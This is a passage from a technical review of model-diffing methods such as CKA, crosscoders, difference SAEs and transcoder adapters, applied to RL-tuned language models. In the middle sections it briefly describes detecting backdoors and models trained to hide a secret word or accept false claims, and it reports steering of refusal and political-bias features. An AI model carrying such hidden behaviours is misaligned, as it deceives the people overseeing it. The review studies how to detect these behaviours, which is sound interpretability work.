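The triangle inequality does apply to the overlap scores in Chan and colleagues' study, because one minus such a score is a metric, but the resulting bound rules out nothing. At k = 10 the drift is 0.516. If two lineages each drifted that far, the bound on the excess divergence would be 1.03, which is more than the largest possible distance of 1. These results are therefore compatible with RL having made the neighbourhoods of separate lineages either much more alike or much less alike.

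### Whether the scores track what models do

In *PRISM*, CKA barely changed during RL, but accuracy rose. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, RL raised the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 64.6% for Llama 3.1 and from 75.5% to 79.5% for Granite-3.3. Nemotron-H improved by about as much as Llama 3.1. Midtraining had changed Nemotron-H's representations the most but lowered its accuracy from 66.6% to 61.6%. Across these stages, the amount of change in CKA was a poor guide to the change in accuracy.

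High similarity did go with similar performance for some other uses of a model. Chan and colleagues tested their embedding models on three sets of tasks, including search and grouping texts by topic. In four pairs, the embedding model built from an RL-tuned model and the one built from its base never differed by more than 0.7 points, while one SFT pair differed by 12 points on the multilingual tasks. RL on mathematics therefore seems to preserve the broad distinctions of meaning that search relies on, and CKA on general text is well suited to detecting changes in these distinctions.

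The link with accuracy may be weak partly because the location of a change matters more than its size. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used only SFT to fine-tune four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They ranked connections by importance to a task, estimating how much the output would change if each connection's signal came from a corrupted input, such as a review with the emotional words masked. Actually replacing the signals of the 400 top-ranked connections cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

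The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where fine-tuning had most changed the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one). CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, to between about 0.7 and 0.9.

One possible explanation for this mismatch is that a layer can be essential to a task because of what it learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change it. Representational changes may still matter, but the study is a good reason not to assume that the layer with the lowest CKA explains a model's new behaviour. When Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and trained on one task, performance on the other was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases. Whether RL produces the same mismatch is an open question.

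The evidence that CKA is related to behaviour is better for models from different lineages. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open models with one another and with themselves, making 276 pairs, and had them play games. In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. A regression that controls for each model's own tendencies estimated about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money. When pairs brainstormed together before writing stories or haiku, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct results, with no clear difference in quality.

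The association held after controlling for differences in general ability, and also after controlling for whether the two models were identical, belonged to one family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. The remaining association was small. Moving from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by 0.060, a figure the text gives in standard deviations but a caption gives as a fraction of the full range. In the two money games, similarity predicted earnings even after controlling for how different the models' choices were, so similarity was not just a sign that the models acted alike.

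The similarity scores in that study ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. They were averages over all pairs of layers, so even a model paired with itself scored below 1. This range is far larger than the drift in *PRISM*. By the steepest slope that Potter and colleagues report for the guessing game, a change of 0.002 in CKA would correspond to a change of about 0.2% in correct guesses. RL changed accuracy on mathematics by up to 21 percentage points while changing CKA by less than 0.002. The two results concern different behaviours, but they suggest that a relationship found across unrelated models is a poor guide to what a small drift means within one lineage.

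Potter and colleagues found the strongest associations in the first third of the layers. They suggest that partners do better when they represent words and basic meanings in similar ways. If so, CKA between lineages may mostly reflect what each model learned in pretraining, and RL could change how the models reason without changing CKA much.

### RL from scratch

In *PRISM*, RL made only tiny changes to networks that already had rich representations. RL that starts from random weights has to build the representations itself, so learning from rewards does not in general leave representations highly similar to what they were before training.

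Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, trained image networks with identical architectures using reinforcement, supervised and unsupervised learning. The RL network served as the visual system of a simulated rodent that had to escape a bowl-shaped valley, jump over gaps, tap an orb twice with the right timing and search a maze. Four kinds of supervised network learned to predict facts about the images, such as which task the rodent was doing. Three kinds of unsupervised network learned to reconstruct images or to recognize which ones were consecutive. The supervised and unsupervised networks learned from images the RL agent had collected.

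The researchers measured how differently each network represented every pair of images in a set of 2,048 test images, then correlated these differences between networks, a method similar to CKA. The RL network was on average the least similar to the others, especially in the first three of the four layers they recorded. Each of its neurons responded to fewer images, and its activity patterns differed greatly between images that a supervised network represented as similar. In most layers, it was most similar to networks trained to identify the rodent's current task, which an agent also needs to know in order to act.

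Lindsay and colleagues trained only one RL network but three copies of every other kind. Those copies closely resembled one another, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter little in this setting, but the study has no noise floor for RL. The result also comes from small vision networks that controlled a body.

The choice of RL algorithm also affects representations. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In a navigation task, the two can perform about equally well with different representations. DQN's representations reflect symmetries of the whole task, while PPO's reflect symmetries of the actions. Similar differences appear in language models, but they depend on the prompt. Most RL on language models uses relatives of PPO, such as GRPO and DAPO, so two developers' models may differ less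 in this way than agents trained with DQN and PPO.

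## How crosscoders find features that two models do not share

Similarity scores such as CKA measure how much two models' activations differ, but they don't identify what is different. A crosscoder is a small network that breaks both models' activations down into one list of features. People can often recognize what a feature stands for, such as a request for harmful instructions. Features found in only one model are candidates for what training added or removed. However, the original method for training crosscoders makes many features look specific to one model when both have them.

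### Sparse features

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so most concepts can't have a neuron to themselves. Researchers assume that each concept instead has a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons. A layer's activations are then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Activations of (−1, 1.74) could mean that the second concept has a strength of 2. They could also mean that the second has a strength of 3 and the other two have strengths of 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The first explanation is more plausible if only a few concepts are relevant to any one text. Features are called sparse when only a few are active at a time.

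A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from one model's activations. Its encoder uses the activations to compute a strength for every feature in a long list, called a dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reproduce the original activations with few active features.

Once a crosscoder has found a feature, researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also test this interpretation by steering the model, which means adding the feature's direction to its activations as it runs, and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected.

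### One dictionary for two models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended this method to several layers or several models at once. To compare a base model with a chat model, a researcher runs both on the same text and records one layer's activations at each token as a pair of lists, b from the base model and c from the chat model.

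The encoder reads both lists and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature j. The decoder has two directions for each feature, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model, and reconstructs each model's activations separately:

b̂ = Σ fⱼuⱼ + constant

ĉ = Σ fⱼvⱼ + constant

Training minimizes

‖b − b̂‖² + ‖c − ĉ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction loss. The third is an L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling every vector, without changing the reconstruction.

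Adding the lengths of a feature's two vectors in the penalty encourages the crosscoder to assign each feature to a single model. If the vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1, shrinking the shorter one to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(0.1² + 1²), the same change would lower it only from 1.005 to 1.

The relative decoder norm sorts the features after training:

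Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖))

The relative norm compares the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model. It is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) classifies a feature as base-only at 0.1 or below, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only at 0.9 or above.

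For example, feature 70149 in one of their crosscoders has a Δ of 0.936. This means its base vector is 12.8% as long as its chat vector, since ½ × (1 + (1 − 0.128)/1) = 0.936. The feature was strongly active when a user asked how to build a bomb, but inactive on three other sensitive or offensive prompts. When the researchers steered the chat model with this feature and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused, citing safety precautions among other reasons, then gave some general information.

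Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 features in each model-specific group. Most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. The shared features usually had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed, possibly because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

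### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and λ is 0.4. For each model, the crosscoder looks for the contribution p that minimizes

(true contribution − p)² + 0.4p

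The best p is the true contribution minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The chat model's reconstruction therefore includes 0.8 of the concept and the base model's includes none, so Δ is exactly 1. The base model still contains the concept, but the crosscoder has left it in the reconstruction error.

In the second artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate features for the two models ("latent" is another word for a feature in the dictionary). Suppose a concept contributes equally to both models. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with a strength of 1 and one vector of length 1, have a penalty of λ each. Both descriptions give the same reconstructions and the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the correct one, which is the shared feature.

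The incorrect description can even use fewer features than the accurate one. If the concept sometimes appears in both models and sometimes in only one, an accurate dictionary needs three features: one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. The crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one active whenever the concept appears in the base model and the other whenever it appears in the chat model.

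Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often active on the same text, as latent decoupling would predict. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active on different text, which suggests that the two models represented a concept the same way but used it in different contexts.

### Testing for false features and avoiding them

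Their test for these artifacts, latent scaling, checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature also helps explain the base model's activations. It takes the feature's strengths and chat vector and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖βfⱼvⱼ − b‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. Fitting the chat activations in the same way gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Suppose the chat model has a concept at every token where the feature is active, and the base model has it at 70% of those tokens with the same strength. Then ν is 0.7, even if the crosscoder has set the feature's base vector to zero.

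To find out which artifact is responsible, they repeat the test on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling. They count a chat-only feature as genuine if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Feature 70149 passes, with an error ratio of −0.01 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22.

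Their remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. With a batch of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 100 features per token on average, BatchTopK multiplies each strength by the summed lengths of the feature's vectors, keeps the strengths with the 200,000 largest products, and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes long vectors, so it no longer favors shrinking a feature's shorter vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages latent decoupling, because two active features use up twice as much of the limit as one.

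They compared the two methods on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
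| Features with scaling ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

BatchTopK found far fewer features that looked chat-only, but many more that were strongly chat-specific by the scaling test. At least 167 of its 301 features with low ratios had a Δ below 0.9, so the usual cutoff also misses real differences. In four other pairs of models, including one pair that differed by RL, 49.5% to 98.3% of the features that looked new under the L1 method were false, compared with at most 13.4% under BatchTopK.

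A low ratio doesn't show that a feature affects behaviour, so Minder and colleagues also added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ. Near the start of responses, adding the higher half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, features with higher Δ reduced the divergence no more than the rest.

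Even with every feature included, each crosscoder reduced the divergence over whole responses by only 59%. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it by slightly more. The features therefore leave out a lot of what makes the chat model behave differently.

### Reserving features for each model

BatchTopK still favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK favours this feature over one that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model.

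This competition also affects what model-specific features look like. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher activity in artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Their explanation is that a model-specific feature has to combine several concepts to get a place in the dictionary. Adding a small set of features that had to be shared and had a lower sparsity penalty made the model-specific ones easier to interpret.

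In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary of their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The decoder can reconstruct A's activations only from A's features and the shared ones, and likewise for B. A feature reserved for A therefore has a decoder vector of exactly zero for B, so it can be learned without being useful to both models.

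The DFC was used to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different lineages and use different tokenizers. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads it as "198" and "9", the method groups each model's tokens until both groups cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each group. This worked for 99.2% of sample texts. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

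The first test used artificial data with a known correct answer. The data contained 2,048 concepts, 102 of which appeared in only one of two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts that it had placed in a reserved section.

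The second test checked whether the shared features matched across the two language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination that other methods had found in Llama, and used the shared part of the dictionary to translate them into Qwen's activations. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it behave much as Llama did. This is good evidence that the shared features match, but it doesn't test the reserved parts of the dictionary.

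The test of the reserved features used a separately trained linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Each feature was used to steer one model and its mapped version to steer the other, and another language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't carry over at all. The DFC's reserved features scored 5 more often than the features that a standard crosscoder marked as most model-specific. A high score could also result from a poor linear map, even if the other model has the feature.

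One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a prompt about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda-like text, while weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. One of Llama's features controlled assertions of American superiority. The party feature and the American one were each tested on 30 prompts, and steering with either strongly affected the model it came from but had almost no effect on the other.

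Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not show that Llama has no concept of those positions, and they do not identify the training stage that produced Qwen's direction.

In three training runs of the DFC with different random seeds, the broad party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so the paper recommends using the method as a first screen, followed by other tests.

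The researcher chooses the number of reserved features, so that number doesn't measure how different two models are. At 5%, each model gets about 6,554 reserved features even if the two models are identical. The DFC could also put a copy of the same concept in each reserved section, much as in latent decoupling. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can work poorly for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, with similar "mirror" features appearing on both sides.

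### Modelling the difference directly

Standard crosscoders can also miss small changes from fine-tuning, because these add little to the reconstruction loss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a term for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(c − b) − Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

Only features outside a designated shared set count towards this sum. They also trained the crosscoder on responses from both models, and both models processed every response. They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given narrow new behaviours, such as hiding a secret word or treating a false claim as true. These models are useful tests because the researchers knew what training had changed. Steering with the features the method found changed the behaviours that training had introduced.

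A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the differences, c − b. This SAE doesn't have to represent anything that stayed the same. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes both methods for a model with 960 activations per layer, where the crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers per token as input and the difference SAE takes 960.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to the work on Gemma 2 2B, reports that a difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in output KL between using base and chat activations, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from a larger dictionary.

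*SAE on activation differences* adds a way to find which features matter for a particular response. The method starts from a token where the base and chat models' predictions differ strongly, then estimates how much adding each feature to the base activations would reduce the KL divergence. In one refusal, steering the base model with the top feature halved the divergence at that token.

But subtraction removes information about how strong a concept was in each model. Suppose two concepts lie along different directions, and one rises in strength from 2 to 5 while the other rises from 0 to 3. The difference is 3 in both cases, although only the second concept is new. A crosscoder with accurate decoder vectors would give them Δ values of 0.8 and 1. A researcher using a difference SAE can apply latent scaling afterwards to tell the two cases apart.

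Neither method shows which layer caused a change. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a change made in layer 5 can be visible in layer 13 even if layer 13 works as before. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces transcoder adapters, which instead model the change in each layer's computation.

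They focus on the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In every layer, they keep the base model's MLP and train a sparse network T to supply what fine-tuning changed:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

Here x is the input to the MLP. The combined model keeps the tuned model's attention layers. Training penalizes the combined model for using many features and for differing from the tuned model in its activations and output probabilities. Each feature therefore describes an input that triggers new computation and the effect of that computation, though the concept the feature responds to may already have existed in the base model.

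Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that had learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses. On text from the tuned model, the two models' most likely next tokens differed 39.2% of the time. When the tuned model was given the base model's MLPs without adapters, its most likely next token differed from the original tuned model's 28.5% of the time. Adding adapters reduced this to 9.2% with an average of 10 active features per layer and token, and to 13.6% with an average of 0.1. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy on reasoning tests. They therefore capture the changes in the MLPs fairly faithfully, but they don't explain any changes in the attention layers.

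| Method | What it models | Can compare separate lineages? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations | Yes, after matching tokens | Small changes compete with shared features |
| Difference SAE | Change in activations | No | New features can look like stronger old ones |
| Transcoder adapter | Change in MLP computation | No | Changes in attention |

The last two methods work only on models whose neurons correspond, for the same reason that weight subtraction does. So the crosscoder is the only one of the three that can directly compare RL-tuned models from different lineages.

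### What a crosscoder can't show

A crosscoder trained on one layer provides no direct evidence about the others. The Gemma crosscoders used layer 13 of 26, so they would miss a feature that first appears in layer 20. Lindsey and colleagues' method can include several layers at once, but this takes more computing power.

The features a crosscoder finds also depend on its training text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* did not use Gemma's official chat format, because that format often broke the base model. When Minder and colleagues examined the replication's crosscoder, they found 265 chat-only features among 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, about 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The missing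 markers probably explain part of the gap, and the replication's smaller dictionary may explain some of it. A crosscoder trained on web pages and ordinary chats could similarly miss features that RL changed only in long mathematical solutions.

It is also hard to tell a new feature from an old one that the model has started to use in more situations. Suppose a base model represents "this step needs checking" at 10 tokens in a text, and the RL-tuned model represents it in the same direction at those 10 tokens and 20 others. Because the crosscoder gives each feature a single strength at each token for both models, it may use a shared feature for the first 10 tokens and a model-specific feature for the other 20. Latent scaling would not correct this, because the base model does not represent the concept at those 20 tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the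 two cases.

Like the similarity scores, a crosscoder compares models on the same text, so it can also miss a change in how often a model writes such checks. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that the differences it does find may be superficial differences in representation rather than in how the models process information.

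## What feature comparisons have found in RL-tuned models

RL seems to change few of a language model's features, mostly by making the model use existing ones more strongly or at different moments. The evidence about which features make an RL-tuned model perform better is weaker. Two studies found small groups of features with large effects but reported no comparison with random features. A third study made that comparison and detected no difference.

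### How much the features change

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared RL and SFT from the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. RL used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, while SFT trained models to imitate correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. On 500 mathematics problems, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 26.0% to 77.0%, and SFT raised it to 68.4%. On SciQ, a science test, RL raised accuracy from 78.5% to 89.5%, but SFT lowered it to 51.8%.

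They then trained crosscoders on the middle layers of each tuned model and its base, using 400 million tokens, half from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and half from general text. Most features were about equally strong in both models. SFT produced many features almost entirely specific to the tuned model and left others that only the base had, while RL led to few of either. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base.

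The setup may exaggerate the contrast. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, so some features that looked specific to one model may not be.

Shi and colleagues also claim that RL keeps reorganizing features throughout training, whereas SFT settles early. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily, while the RL lists barely overlapped until near the end of training. But separately trained dictionaries can differ considerably even when the model hasn't changed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which SAEs trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. Few features stand out after RL, so most of the RL top 50 may be nearly tied,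 and a small difference between crosscoders would change their ranking. Training several crosscoders on one RL checkpoint would show how much of the turnover comes from the method.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by training one SAE on activations from the base and all the RL checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. The base, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned before it was trained on mathematics with GRPO. Only about ten features changed substantially, and they changed gradually. The largest change in average strength was 0.060 at layer 27, near the output, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step grew stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

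An SAE trained only on the base also still works fairly well after RL. *SAEPO* (2026) uses such an SAE to assign credit during RL. After training, 94.3% to 97.1% of the base's 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the 1,000 most active. This mainly shows that common features stayed common, because a new feature that is rarely active would hardly affect the figure. On mathematics, the cosine between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, so the unexplained share of an activation's squared length rose from roughly 8% to as much as 13%. The increase could come from new features, which an SAE trained on the base does not include, or just from small shifts in old ones.

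### The noise floor for features

Chen and colleagues measured how much features differ between reruns of the same training. They applied SAEs to layers 14 and 22 of Qwen3-1.7B and listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together on 500 general texts. The distance between two models is the share of all listed pairs that appear in only one model's list.

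| Training on function calling | Distance from base | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT moved the model well beyond the noise floor. The GRPO models were about as far from one another as from the base, even though GRPO had improved their function calling. RL may still have changed the features, because a small change common to all the runs could fall below the noise floor. That floor may also be too high for GRPO, since the runs differed in length and one used a different reward. The texts were general, so a change that appears only during function calls would not show up.

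Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of reruns limits how low the p-value can be. If training does nothing beyond what a rerun would do, the base is effectively one more run, so with k reruns any of the k + 1 models could be the odd one out. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/(k + 1), even if the base is further from every run than any two runs are from each other. Four reruns give at best 0.20, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns.

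The public Tülu 3 models, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. The lists of pairs from before and after SFT had an overlap of 0.669, compared with 0.796 for DPO and 0.906 for RL with GRPO. Another version, trained with PPO from the same DPO model, had an overlap of 0.903 with the GRPO version. The two RL models thus differed from each other about as much as the GRPO model differed from the DPO model.

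A second control is to measure the base model. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO models, 1% of the active features in layer 22 received over 40% of the total weight of the links from layer 14. The base model had this concentration too, so a researcher who looked only at the RL-tuned models could mistake it for an effect of RL.

### Features that seem to carry the gains

Shi and colleagues looked for features behind RL's improvement on tests outside mathematics. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and selected features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. Fifty features were selected on all five tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

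Setting these features to zero in the RL models made them fail 14.0% to 46.2% of those questions. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models made them answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly. The effects also appeared on two tests that were not used to select the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control generalization and that the base models already had the knowledge they needed.

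The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The RL model starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On LogiQA, a reasoning test with four options per question, amplifying the features raised the base models' scores by 23.3 and 24.0 points, close to the 25 points expected from random guessing. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 55.6-point gain on SciQ, so the features may have a real effect there.

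Results on some of the selected questions may also reflect chance more than generalization. RL lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 77.6% to 76.1%, so it corrected fewer answers than it made wrong. A stronger test would intervene on equally active random features and score every question, including those the base model already answered correctly.

### Tool use and a single feature

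In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned through RL to write tool calls in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders on 40,000 web texts and 40,000 tool-use examples. Twelve were standard and 36 were Dedicated Feature Crosscoders (DFCs), which reserve part of the dictionary for each model.

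The main results come from replacing a model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction while the model responded to 100 new prompts. The RL model named one of the available tools in 19% of its original responses and in an average of 50.1% after the replacement, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across crosscoders. The base model's rate rose from 0% to an average of 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points.

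Neither figure measures the effect of RL-specific features, because the reconstruction uses shared features too. Surprisingly, the imperfect reconstruction also works better than the original activations. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder discards activity irrelevant to tool use. Half of the crosscoder's training text was tool use, so the reconstruction may also pull activations towards those typical of such text. This could explain the base model's gain as well. The base model named tools only in ordinary prose and never produced the required format. A crosscoder trained on the same text with two copies of the base model would be a useful control, because RL could not have caused any improvement it produced.

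The comparison of crosscoder types is inconclusive. The base gained 8.9 points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with DFCs, which fits the idea that reserving features keeps the RL model's ability out of the base. But the p-value was 0.12, so a difference at least this large would arise about 12% of the time if the two types had the same average effect. Shportko and colleagues therefore do not claim a difference. All 48 crosscoders also describe a single RL run, so even a clear result might not hold for other runs.

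In a steering test on 40 prompts, multiplying the strength of one reserved feature by 32 raised the RL model's rate of correct tool choice by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 47.9 to 82.1). A standard crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best gain of 70 points, but two of its features gave 57.5. Shared features in the DFC gave up to 62.5. So the reserved feature is an efficient way to trigger tool calls, but other features can trigger them too.

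The 65-point figure is the best result from many combinations of features and strengths, and nobody has repeated it on new prompts. Steering with the features reserved for the base model had no effect, but those features have zero-length vectors in the RL model, so this result only checks the software. The steered feature responds to formatting markers such as the one that opens a tool call, so it may start the tool-call template while the rest of the model chooses the tool. Shportko and colleagues describe their interventions as changing how readily the model makes tool calls, not whether it can make them.

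### Features that recur but do not matter

Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version tuned on mathematics by GRPO with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Their crosscoders found features specific to one of the two models, and these features recurred when they retrained the crosscoder with a different random seed. In a test on 100 problems, removing these features did not have a detectably greater effect than removing random features of matched magnitude.

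Two controls compared the base model with itself. In the first, both sides of each crosscoder received identical activations. None of the 12 crosscoders found any model-specific features, so the method does not produce false differences from identical inputs.

In the second, the two sides received the base model's activations on different halves of the data. The crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many one-sided features as in the real comparison, and these recurred about as reliably across seeds. Suppose the text on one side mentions fractions and the unrelated text on the other side, as usual, doesn't. A shared "fractions" feature would add the concept to both reconstructions, making one of them less accurate. The crosscoder therefore does better with a separate feature for each side, even though the same model produced both sets of activations.

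The second control is much more extreme than comparing a base model with its descendant on the same text, but it shows that a feature can look specific to one model and recur across seeds without representing anything the model learned. Recurrence across seeds rules out an accident of crosscoder training but provides little evidence about whether the feature affects behaviour. The negative result is also limited, because 100 problems are too few to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

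### Rebuilding the tuned model from its base

Another approach tries to reproduce the effects of training by modifying the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids for nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a very small SAE on sentences from each tuned model's reasoning, which gave 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that improved the base's predictions of the tuned model's next token when added to the base's activations.

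In the hybrid, both models read the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the tuned model's activations determine the category, and the base writes the token while steered in the corresponding direction. The recovered share of the improvement is

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

The four RL-tuned models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, which ran RL directly on pretrained Qwen2.5 bases. Their hybrids recovered 76% on average across three sets of mathematics problems. The paper gives 11% for SFT, which matches the average only if it includes a model that had both SFT and RL. The four purely SFT-trained models average about 8%. The clearest comparison is between three models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

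| Tuned model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B (RL) | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then RL) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

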